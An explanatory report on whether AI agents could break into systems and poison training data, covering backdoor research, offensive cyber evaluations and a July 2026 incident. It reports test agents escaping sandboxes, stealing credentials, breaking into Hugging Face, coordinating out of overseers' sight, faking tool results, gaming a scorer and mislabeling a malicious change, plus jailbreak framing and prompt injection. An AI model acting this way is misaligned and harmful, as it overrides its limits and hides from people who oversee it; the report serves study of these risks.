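# Autonomous AI agents that find vulnerabilities and poison training data: how it could happen, what has been shown, and how far to worry

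## The feared chain of events and the ideas needed to follow it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take many actions towards a goal without a person choosing each one. Data poisoning means adding or changing the examples a model learns from to make the trained model behave as the poisoner wants. Some AI security researchers worry that an agent could find a weakness in a computer system and use it to change training data or a published model, planting hidden behaviour that later users inherit. Experiments and incidents have shown parts of this sequence separately, but as of early December 2026, no public account describes an AI agent carrying out the whole sequence outside a laboratory.

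A made-up example shows how this could happen. An agent with internet access is working through a long task when it finds a password that an engineer left in a public file. The password opens an account that can edit a popular dataset, a collection of text that many developers download to train their models. The agent adds a few hundred documents, roughly the quantity that *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) examined. Each reads like a forum answer or a technical note and links a certain phrase to a certain action. Months later, a company trains a model on the dataset, tests it, finds nothing wrong and sells it as a coding assistant. The assistant works well until a customer's project contains the phrase, which causes it to send the customer's passwords to a stranger.

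For the story to come true, five things have to happen:

1. Attempting it. The agent has to try, whether on someone's orders or not.
2. Gaining write access. It needs the power to change files, data or models, as opposed to only reading them.
3. Making the poison take effect. The documents have to get past any filters, enter a training run and leave a mark that later training does not rub out.
4. Escaping notice. The dataset's maintainers, the developer and the testers all have to miss it, and go on missing it.
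5. Causing harm. The phrase has to turn up in front of a working model that is in a position to do damage.

Each link depends on the ones before it. If each had an even chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would succeed about three times in a hundred. These odds are invented, and with enough agents, the number of attempts would matter as much as the odds of each attempt. Still, the arithmetic shows why a striking demonstration of one link leaves the rest largely uncertain.

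The evaluation organisation METR divides a related question in a similar way. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether agents inside AI companies could start running without human knowledge or permission, and sorts the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Whether an agent attempts the tampering depends on motive. Getting write access and making working poison depend on means, and escaping notice depends largely on opportunity. The harm at the end doesn't fit neatly into any of the three, because it depends on what another company later does with the model.

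Of the five, write access is what people most readily picture as hacking. An agent might get it through a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they are not permitted to do. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not know about, so no fix exists. A leaked password works just as well, and some routes need no break-in. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can do nothing except get documents into the text that a developer collects from the public web. On that assumption, getting write access takes almost no effort, and the hard part is making the poison work.

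Human attackers could follow the same path. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a scenario set in 2028 in which Chinese intelligence officers steal the credentials of engineers at an AI company, work out how the company filters its data, and flood public code repositories with material that passes the filters. The resulting coding agent writes subtly flawed software whenever it detects signs of an American project, and the company takes nine months to find out. Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned AI agents among the actors who might mount such an attack, along with nation-states, insiders and terrorist organisations. An AI agent would mainly change who carries out the attack in their scenario, and possibly who decides to mount it.

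### How developers make a model, and where tampering can enter

Developers start work on a model by collecting data. They scrape enormous amounts of text from the public web and download datasets compiled by others. Anyone who can publish a web page can therefore offer material for a future model but can't make a developer keep it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* that some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses. Someone who buys one of the listed domains can then replace what later downloaders receive from it without changing the list.

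The next step is pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across the whole collection. The computer adjusts a very long list of numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions, and these weights determine how the model behaves. Poisoned data already in the collection influences the weights at this stage. An intruder inside the developer's systems could also, for example, change the mixture of data or the training code.

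A freshly pretrained model continues text but makes a poor assistant. Fine-tuning, a later and smaller round of training, shapes particular behaviour. Developers show the model good answers, reward it for responses that people prefer, and set it practice tasks that a program can score. Hu and colleagues treat this later data as usually private and safe, a reasonable simplification for studying whether poison from the web can outlast clean fine-tuning. But developers often gather such data through outside contractors, and an attacker could be among them.

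Fine-tuning a model to act as an agent gives attackers another way to poison its training data. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, describe a common shortcut in which a developer has a strong "teacher" agent browse websites or use tools, records what it does, and trains a cheaper model on the recordings. If a page that the teacher visits contains hidden instructions, the teacher may follow them, and the recording then becomes a training example. Such instructions, known as prompt injection, normally affect only the agent that reads them, and only while it reads them, but training on the recording makes the effect last. Boisvert and colleagues call this method environment poisoning. The attacker needs to control a web page or a tool's output but doesn't need access to the developer's dataset.

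The next stage is publication. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model as an online service, while others release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, alter and republish. An attacker can then skip the training data and change the weights directly, which NIST calls model poisoning, as distinct from data poisoning. Poisoning data requires guessing, months ahead, how a stranger will train on it. An attacker who alters weights can test the result before uploading it, but must then persuade people to download that copy or get write access to the page they already download from.

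The last step is reuse, in which other companies take the published model, fine-tune it for their own purposes and connect it to email, databases or code. A product's supply chain consists of the packages, datasets, models and services it takes from others, and an AI product has a long one. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists these possible carriers of tampering: the model files, the adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify a model), the tokenizers that cut text into pieces, the code that runs the model, and the plug-ins around it. A company at the end of the chain may have made no mistakes with its own data and still inherit someone else's tampering. Boisvert and colleagues add that because so many products are built on so few base models, one compromised base model could reach thousands of deployments.

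All this puts a long gap between planting the poisoned data and the harm. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, distinguishes between when an attacker inserts something malicious and when it activates. An agent could edit a dataset in a minute, but the edit would not affect a model until someone trained one on that data.

### What a model backdoor is

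A model backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular input, the trigger, appears. Boisvert and colleagues write it down compactly. Let *o* be everything the agent currently observes, *t* the trigger, and π the model's policy, meaning the rule that turns observations into actions:

$$\pi(o)=\begin{cases}\pi^{\dagger}(o) & \text{if } t \text{ appears in } o\\ \pi^{\star}(o) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

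Here π† is the malicious policy and π* is the normal, useful one. The formula describes the attacker's ideal. A real model's behavior is probabilistic, so it may sometimes ignore the trigger or, worse for the attacker, misbehave without it.

Researchers therefore need to measure at least two things. One is the attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which the model shows the planted behaviour when the trigger is present. The other is how well the model does its ordinary work, since a backdoor that ruined the product would soon be noticed. Testers who check only ordinary work can easily miss a backdoor because they don't know what phrase to try.

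Different papers do not always measure success rates the same way. Boisvert and colleagues report the percentage of tasks in which the agent performs the malicious action. For their headline figures, Hu and colleagues count a prompt as a success if the agent misbehaves at least once in 32 tries. They reason that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This is reasonable, but it can raise the reported rate a lot. If a model misbehaves on 2 per cent of single tries, and the tries are independent, it will misbehave at least once in 32 tries about 48 per cent of the time.

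The kind of trigger also matters. A rare string of characters almost never occurs by accident, so the backdoor is unlikely to activate during testing, but the attacker must later place the string where the deployed model will read it. Hu and colleagues contrast this with an ordinary string that occurs naturally in the intended victim's environment, such as a company's name in a file path, which leaves the attacker nothing to do after the poisoning. The phrase in the opening story was of this second kind. With a rare string, the attacker would have needed another break-in.

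Programmers have used "backdoor" for much longer to mean a concealed way into ordinary software. Someone who finds the code for that kind of backdoor can read it to work out what it does, then delete it and release a corrected version. A model backdoor is in the weights, mixed in with everything else the model has learned, and Banerjee and Aarne stress that poisoned data can leave no obvious trace in the finished system. If someone altered a model after its release, comparing it with the original will show that the weights changed, but not what the change does. But if the model was trained on poisoned data from the start, there is no clean original to compare it with.

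The two kinds can also occur in one incident. A file presented as a model may contain ordinary malicious code that runs when somebody opens it. This is a software attack even though the file came from a model-sharing site. In Banerjee and Aarne's story, the model itself is backdoored, and it writes software with flaws of the older kind, which people can find by reading the code.

Some hidden behaviours have no fixed trigger. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes a spectrum that runs from backdoors with a fixed trigger towards "secret loyalties", in which a model covertly advances the interests of a particular person or organisation across many situations, by means that nobody need have specified in advance. Most experimental work on poisoning concerns the simpler, fixed-trigger end.

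### Misuse, reckless task pursuit and sabotage

The first link in the chain is an attempt, which can be a person's idea or the agent's. In misuse, a person orders the attack and an agent carries it out, as when a criminal tells an agent to get into a dataset's account and plant a backdoor. In reckless task pursuit, an agent does harm nobody asked for because the harm helps it complete its assigned task. For example, an agent told to raise a model's test score might write the test's answers into a shared dataset, spoiling it for everyone else who uses it. In sabotage, an agent undermines a system to pursue an aim nobody gave it. While helping to train its successor, for instance, it might slip in examples that make the successor resist correction.

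Not every classification separates misuse, recklessness and sabotage. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) sorts harm by the intent of the operator, the person or company running the agent, into deliberate abuse by malicious operators and unintentional harm under benign ones. That works well for deciding whom to hold responsible, but it groups recklessness with sabotage because the operator meant no harm in either case, and the two are very different in the feared chain. NIST's definition of an agent refers to actions in service of an "externally-specified goal", which covers misuse and recklessness but excludes an agent with a goal of its own.

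How plausible the chain is depends on the motive behind it. Misuse is easy to explain because people already want to do such things, and the open questions are about skill and detection. A reckless agent is less likely to plant a backdoor that waits for a trigger, because its task ends in hours or days, and a phrase that will set off some other model next year does nothing to finish it. Such an agent might well damage a dataset or a published package while pursuing its task, though. Sabotage is the best explanation for a delayed backdoor, but it also requires the most of the agent, which would need an aim that outlasts its task and some reason to expect that a later model will serve that aim.

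Still, people often cite evidence for one of these as evidence for another. When researchers poison a model in a laboratory, they supply the intent themselves, so the result is evidence of whether poisoning works, not of whether an agent would choose to do it. Break-ins that nobody ordered are evidence that agents may attempt harmful actions, but usually out of recklessness. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents that entered the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026 did so mainly to learn how to fool the program scoring their tests. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its own models had entered outside systems. It used the word "recklessness" and found no goals beyond the assigned task.

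Much of the published material on sabotage lists possibilities. Anthropic's sabotage risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, which METR (2026) reviewed, lists eight pathways of concern, including poisoning the training data of future models and leaving backdoors in code for those models to use. Listing a pathway means that it is worth investigating, not that it has happened. In its June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) wrote that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to have done so. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

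Even with the full record, it can be hard to tell why an agent misbehaved in a single case. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study that collects reports of AI misbehaviour from public sources, gives the example of a coding agent that deletes files it was not supposed to touch. The deletion alone doesn't show whether the agent was pursuing some other objective or had misread or forgotten its instructions. The study's scoring favours error when the evidence is unclear. That seems right for now, although error becomes a less plausible explanation as models get better at understanding what people ask of them.

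## How well AI agents find and exploit weaknesses when told to

AI agents can break into many computers that have known flaws, and the best have taken over a well-defended test network that had no deliberately planted way in. Researchers ordered the attacks in both cases, so the results measure the agents' skill, not whether they would attack without being told to.

An agent works much like a penetration tester, someone hired to break into an organisation's systems and report the weaknesses. It surveys the target to learn which programs are running, guesses which one has a flaw, tries an attack, and uses the result to revise its guess. *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes one successful run by an agent using the model Qwen3-235B. The agent first tried to log in to a server with an obvious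 password. After three failures, it decided that the login service was probably secure and turned to a database program on the same machine. One ready-made attack failed twice, so the agent chose another. That attack failed too, because of a conflict in the agent's own settings. The agent fixed the conflict and then got in.

Automatic scanners have done parts of this job for decades. A scanner checks a machine against a list of known flaws, and a script can launch a prepared attack, but neither can adapt much when something unexpected happens. A language model can read an error message written for people, work out what went wrong and write new code in response. *LLMs as Hackers* (2023) compared language models with traditional automated tools on one narrow task, turning limited access to a Linux computer into full control. GPT-3.5-Turbo roughly matched the tools. GPT-4-Turbo beat them, succeeding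 in 33 to 66 per cent of cases, compared with 75 per cent for human professionals.

### Tests on known flaws

Researchers at the University of Illinois produced some of the best-known early results. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (2024), they told agents to hack practice websites without saying which flaw to look for. An agent running on GPT-4 exploited 11 of the 15 flaws within five tries. GPT-3.5 exploited one, and the open-source models exploited none. In another study by the group, which used published flaws in real software, GPT-4 was far better at exploiting flaws that were described to it than at finding them itself. It exploited 87 per cent of them with the public description and 7 per cent without it, according to *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026).

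Luo and colleagues gave their agents no description of the flaws. They took 30 published flaws in free software, each of which lets an attacker run commands on the machine, and built ten servers for each one. Every server ran the flawed program alongside one or three sound ones, so the agent had to work out which to attack. The agent received the server's network address, two tools for identifying software, and Metasploit, a widely used library of ready-made attacks. The researchers stopped each try after about 40 minutes or 40 steps, and counted a server as breached if the agent gained control of it in at least one of three tries.

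The 19 models tested breached between 10.7 and 69.3 per cent of the servers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best, breaching 69.3 per cent of servers with one sound program and 68.7 per cent of those with three, so the extra programs hardly affected it. Models that scored higher on a general test of ability also tended to breach more servers, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.83 for the two kinds of server. This suggests that making a model better at reasoning and using tools will probably make it better at hacking too. The newest of the 19 came out in December 2025, so current models would very likely do better.

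But the test is weak evidence of how well models find new flaws. Gemini 3 Pro broke into one server through a flaw disclosed about three months after its training data ended, and Luo and colleagues describe such flaws as unknown to the model. The model identified the program, searched Metasploit for it and ran the attack it found. This skill is useful to an attacker but very different from discovering a zero-day. The tools also limited the results. Luo and colleagues traced 46 per cent of failures to tools that could not identify the program or had no attack for it, and another 42 per cent to models misusing their tools.

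### Tests on whole networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests longer attacks. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each of a set of hacking tasks, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this length had been doubling every 4.7 months as of February 2026, compared with its November 2025 estimate of every eight months. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded the faster trend. It is hard to tell by how much, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

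A valuable break-in usually takes many steps, so AISI also builds ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two early ranges, one for a 32-step attack on a company network and one for a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Results improved by a similar amount each time the researchers multiplied the computing budget, with no sign of levelling off. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the company attack, and Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that it initially succeeded in three of ten attempts. A later version finished the company attack six times in ten and the industrial attack three times in ten. Neither network had active defences, and the models began with access to a machine inside the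 network.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research. It has separate zones for ordinary staff, administrators and researchers, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. The models had to gain administrative control of the research zone. Unlike in earlier ranges, the designers had not built in a route for them to find.

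The prediction failed within the year. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. In Luo and colleagues' test, by contrast, the agents mostly searched a library for an attack that fitted.

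The models had some help. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make public versions refuse such work. A setup error let the models reach internal services directly, without first breaking into an outward-facing machine, though they still had no passwords. A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was small and nobody was watching it or responding to alarms. It had no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

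Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Zero Energy is therefore strong evidence that a model already inside a carefully configured network can find its own way through it, but weaker evidence that a model can get in from outside or stay hidden.

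Safeguards on the leading models may not limit access to this ability for long. In mid-2026 AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Someone who downloads a model can train it further to remove its refusals, and no company can cut off their access. Haigh expects open models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027.

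### A worm that devises its own attacks

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. Older worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so fixing the flaws they exploit stops them. For *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Toronto, built a worm with an AI agent that works out an attack for each machine it meets. They used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that runs on a single graphics processor, the kind of chip used for most AI models. The worm can install the model on suitable machines it captures, so its spread does not depend on an AI company's service.

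The researchers released the agent 15 times, for a week each, into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that included Linux servers, Windows systems and small connected devices. On average it gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62 per cent of the network. Some machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training. When given public advisories about these flaws, the agent gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A small model could therefore turn a new advisory into a working attack, possibly before many organisations had installed the fix.

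Individual attacks failed more often than the overall spread suggests. Over the 15 runs the agent made 954 attempts. It identified the right flaw in 785 of them, took full control in 346 and copied itself in 306. It therefore took control in 36 per cent of all attempts. Guan and colleagues report 44 per cent because they count only the attempts in which the agent identified the flaw. When it identified the flaw but still failed, the cause was usually faulty attack code rather than a bad plan. The worm spread widely anyway because other copies kept returning to machines where earlier attacks had failed.

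The test network made this much easier than a real one would. Every machine had at least one planted flaw, and none had antivirus software, an active firewall or a system for detecting intruders. The researchers also wrote special tools for the copying stage because the model made too many mistakes without them. In the main runs, the model ran on a shared pool of processors outside the simulated network. In a separate test, the worm installed its own model on a captured machine in about 69 per cent of 32 attempts. The researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding. The experiment shows that even a modest model can keep an attack going from machine to machine for days, but it did not test how long such a worm would last on a network with defenders.

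### Attackers who already use agents

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for espionage. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but people chose the targets and made the important decisions, such as when to move from surveying a system to attacking it and which data to take. The agent also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so its operators had to check its results.

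Some attackers now want to remove those human decisions. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in the summer of 2026 researchers at the security company Symantec captured the instructions of an agent designed to take up to 100,000 actions without approval. They used a honeypot, a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service. The agent looks for such services so that it can run on a model someone else pays for. Its instructions included about 74 tools for tasks such as scanning the internet, stealing databases and passwords, and managing captured machines. They also described password theft as ordinary software development to get past the models' safeguards.

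Symantec's honeypot did not run the agent's tools, so the capture shows what the agent's makers intended but not how often it succeeds. None of the agent's techniques were new, but its design would let someone with little skill give it a goal and wait, which the operators of the 2025 campaign could not do. The number of attacks seems to be rising. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. "AI-assisted" also covers attacks that people directed throughout, though.

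### How much repeated tries help

An agent that usually fails can still be dangerous if trying again is cheap. Suppose each try succeeds with probability *p*, and no try affects another. The chance that *k* tries all fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If *p* is 2 per cent, the chance that all 100 tries fail is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is about 87 per cent. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, and at that price 100 tries would cost about $17,000.

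Real tries are not independent, mainly because some targets are much weaker than others. Suppose every try succeeds against 2 per cent of targets and no try succeeds against the rest. A single try at a random target then has a 2 per cent chance of success, and making 100 tries at that target does not raise the chance, because every try has the same result. If instead each try has a 4 per cent chance against half of all targets and no chance against the other half, at least one of 100 tries at a random target will succeed about 49 per cent of the time. Whenever targets differ in this way, the formula overstates the chance that repeated tries at one target will succeed.

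The same problem makes it hard to work out a single-try success rate from Luo and colleagues' best result, in which a model breached 69.3 per cent of servers within three tries. If all the servers were equally difficult and the tries were independent, the rate would be 33 per cent. But where Metasploit had no suitable attack, a third try was hardly more likely to succeed than the first. Depending on how much the servers differed, the average single-try rate could be anywhere from 23 to 69 per cent.

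The results of separate attempts can also be linked. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and a failed attack may alert a defender who then fixes the weakness. But the Toronto worm's copies shared the passwords they found, so an early success could make later attacks easier.

Repeated attempts help an attacker much more if any target will do. In the example where 2 per cent of targets are wide open, trying 100 different targets brings the chance of at least one success back to 87 per cent. This applies to a criminal willing to poison any popular dataset, but not to a spy who needs one particular company's data.

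### What a break-in does not give

Most systems that attackers breach hold no training data or model weights. In Luo and colleagues' test, success meant being able to run commands on a single server. The Toronto worm needed only another machine to run on, and the agent that Symantec captured sought passwords, databases and computing power to mine cryptocurrency. To poison a model, an agent would have to get from such a machine to a place where someone keeps a dataset or publishes a model.

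Stolen credentials are the most likely way for an attacker to get from a compromised computer to the training data. An engineer's laptop may contain no training data but still store a key that gives access to the company's data collection or its account on a model-sharing site, and an attacker can use that key from anywhere. Zero Energy was closer to this situation than the other tests, because the models gained control of a research company's Windows systems. But AI developers often store their data and train their models on cloud services, and the Zero Energy range didn't include any.

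A model-sharing site such as Hugging Face is a more direct target because it holds many organisations' models and datasets in one place. Even there, an intruder may get in without write access, because an account that can read a dataset often can't change it.

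## Break-ins by AI agents that nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face without being told to. They obtained accounts with write access, ran their own code on the site's servers and copied private data. As far as the investigations have found, they did not alter any model or dataset that the public uses. Anthropic has disclosed four smaller cases, including one in which an agent published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

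### The test and the message board

The OpenAI agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks. Each task requires an agent to use a particular flaw in a program to extract a secret piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, closed environments that it intended to keep off the internet. It switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an unreleased research model did most of what followed. OpenAI had trained that model to persist at long tasks and to work with other agents. Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, attribute about 5 per cent of the agents to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and nearly all the rest to the research model.

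Many ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the flaw the agent has to use doesn't give access to the flag. The test's makers did not intend this, but it is hard to tell in advance which flaws will work. In OpenAI's testing, there were 198 tasks that no model had ever solved. Agents stuck on an impossible task tended to look for another way to pass.

Artifactory, an internal software package store that many agents shared, was one of the few things they could reach from the sandbox. In May, during training, an agent that could not find a file it needed left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and began leaving their own. By the end of May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, and by the end of June they had taken administrative control of it. Their activity overloaded the store on July 4. OpenAI took it offline, replaced it with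 a clean copy, blocked the route the agents had used to gain control, and resumed testing on July 7.

The agents had a new message board running the next day. Wijk and colleagues found that by July 13, about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the tasks they discussed, 93 per cent were among the 198 that no model had solved. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably make the volunteers fail their own tasks but might teach the other agents something useful.

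Much of this effort was unnecessary. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed that the scoring program would check the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent days looking for ways to fool this check, which OpenAI was not running. They could have submitted the calculated flags and passed.

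### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents' search led them to Hugging Face because they thought it might hold data from other runs of the test. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who examined the agents' written reasoning, think the agents mainly wanted clues about the scorer, since many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. It confirmed that the accounts had write access and posted the credentials to the board. Early the next morning, an agent uploaded a dataset crafted for the attack, which caused a Hugging Face server to reveal some of the company's credentials. By that afternoon, an agent could run commands on a server, and hundreds of others had abandoned their projects to join in. About 700 agents eventually took part. Wijk and colleagues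 found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

The agents ran code on 41 production workers, the machines that process datasets for the live site. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access in several clusters, or groups of machines managed together. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud services, internal messaging and private code. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private datasets, including a 731-megabyte file from a related hacking test. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* reconstructs 17,613 actions the agents took between July 9 and July 13.

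The attack slowed partly by chance. At about 01:30 on July 12, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main organisers the investigators had identified. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process shut them down, but do not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

### How long OpenAI took to notice

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI, which did not yet suspect its own models, contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

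On July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Agents there were using a key that earlier agents had stolen and left in the package store. They took administrative control of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. While dealing with this, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' saved files and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them. On July 20, nine days after the first Hugging Face server had leaked its credentials, the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident.

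OpenAI had seen earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams noticed that an agent was using the message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found the board, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. When the package store failed a week later, the incident response leaders still did not understand that agents were coordinating. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signs could have prompted an earlier response.

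The agents made little effort to hide from people. They were very interested in falsifying their own records, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked tool results. But these fakes were small tests, and the agents' reasoning was about deceiving the automated scorer. OpenAI also found little sign that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers. People missed the significance of what the agents were doing even though the agents wrote openly about their plans.

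### What the agents changed

The 14 stolen accounts had write access, which made them the most direct route to poisoning training data. The possible damage depends on whose accounts they were, and OpenAI's report does not name them. Any of them might have held an abandoned student project or a dataset that thousands of developers use.

The agents put their own datasets on the site as tools for the break-in. Some of the files caused Hugging Face's servers to leak data or run commands. Other public datasets carried instructions to the captured servers or stored what the agents had stolen. The security company HiddenLayer found two of these public datasets, and SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that they held 544 items, of which the company retrieved 510. The items included hacking tools, command output and stolen files. A developer who scraped everything on the site might have picked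 some of this up, but it was not designed to teach a model anything.

OpenAI says the agents had the equivalent of an administrator's access to one Hugging Face cluster, but it was read-only. In other clusters, they created new programs with high privileges, which shows that they could modify the machines there. They also forged a key for reading files in Hugging Face's internal storage. With so many credentials, the agents might have found a way to overwrite a popular model. OpenAI describes no attempt, and the break-in did not test whether one would have worked.

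On July 13, an agent used a stolen key to edit one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and open a draft pull request, which is a proposal to add a change to the main version of a program. Wijk and colleagues describe the change as malicious and say that the agent falsely labeled it as something harmless. The proposal set off Hugging Face's automated checks, which ran the agent's code and sent a signal over the network, but the change never entered the main version or the live site. Someone might try to get poisoned data past a dataset's maintainers in the same way, by labeling a harmful edit as a routine one.

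The closest parallel to the feared chain of events took place inside OpenAI. On July 9, agents began trying to replace a trusted container image, a ready-made package of software from which a computer can start a program. The image contained the target that agents had to attack in a related test, and the agents wanted a version that was easier to break into. They published their own image on an outside service and got OpenAI's package store to save it under the trusted name. Any machine that then requested the original from the store could have received and run the agents' version.

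OpenAI confirmed that the swap worked but found no evidence that any machine loaded the false image. Wijk and colleagues, whose evidence ended on July 13, also never saw the store supply a modified target. The agents had therefore altered a trusted item in a supply chain, apparently without any machine using it. An agent that poisoned a dataset would likewise need someone to train on it. The swap might also have helped the agents pass the test they were taking, a reason they would not have had for planting a backdoor.

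The agents also made at least one change on another company's service. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol used leaked account credentials to give a user's software repository a new label that pointed to an image. OpenAI found no evidence that the agents affected the service beyond using this account.

OpenAI's agents also influenced what later versions of their own model learned, apparently without planning to. They had not hidden a trigger or chosen what the model should learn, but their cheating became part of its training. In the kind of training OpenAI was using, a model attempts tasks and learns to repeat whatever earned a reward. One agent, which had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, found a way into the place where the original was stored and copied it. It received the reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI found that this sort of unauthorised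 probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model. Some of that training took place while the first message board and the route to the internet were open.

### What "no evidence of tampering" can establish

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces, the small applications that people run on its site. It makes a stronger statement about the company's container images and published packages, which it describes as "verified clean". A company can verify a package by comparing it with a copy it knows to be good. But users upload and change their own models and datasets all the time, so Hugging Face often cannot know what a file should contain.

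Failing to find evidence is more informative when the search was likely to find it. Let *p* be the chance of tampering that someone would have estimated before the search, and *d* the chance that the search would detect tampering if it had happened. If the search finds nothing, and it never raises false alarms, the remaining chance of tampering is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

Suppose *p* is 10 per cent. A search that would catch 80 per cent of tampering lowers the chance to about 2 per cent, while one that would catch only 20 per cent lowers it to about 8 per cent. These numbers are invented, and neither company has published an estimate of *d*.

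A search for tampering is most likely to miss an edit made with a stolen account, because the site would record the edit as the owner's. To recognise it, investigators would need the attacker's logs, the owner's memory, or a login at an odd time or place. A few hundred poisoned documents in a large dataset could also look normal to anyone who read them. Hugging Face published its finding only three days after shutting the agents out, while it was still assessing whether they had reached customers' data.

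There are still good reasons to believe the finding. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded actions to search, including some of the agents' own logs. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's explanation that it recovered those logs from an outside machine the agents used to launch the attack. An intruder can delete records from a server it controls, but removing matching records from several places is harder.

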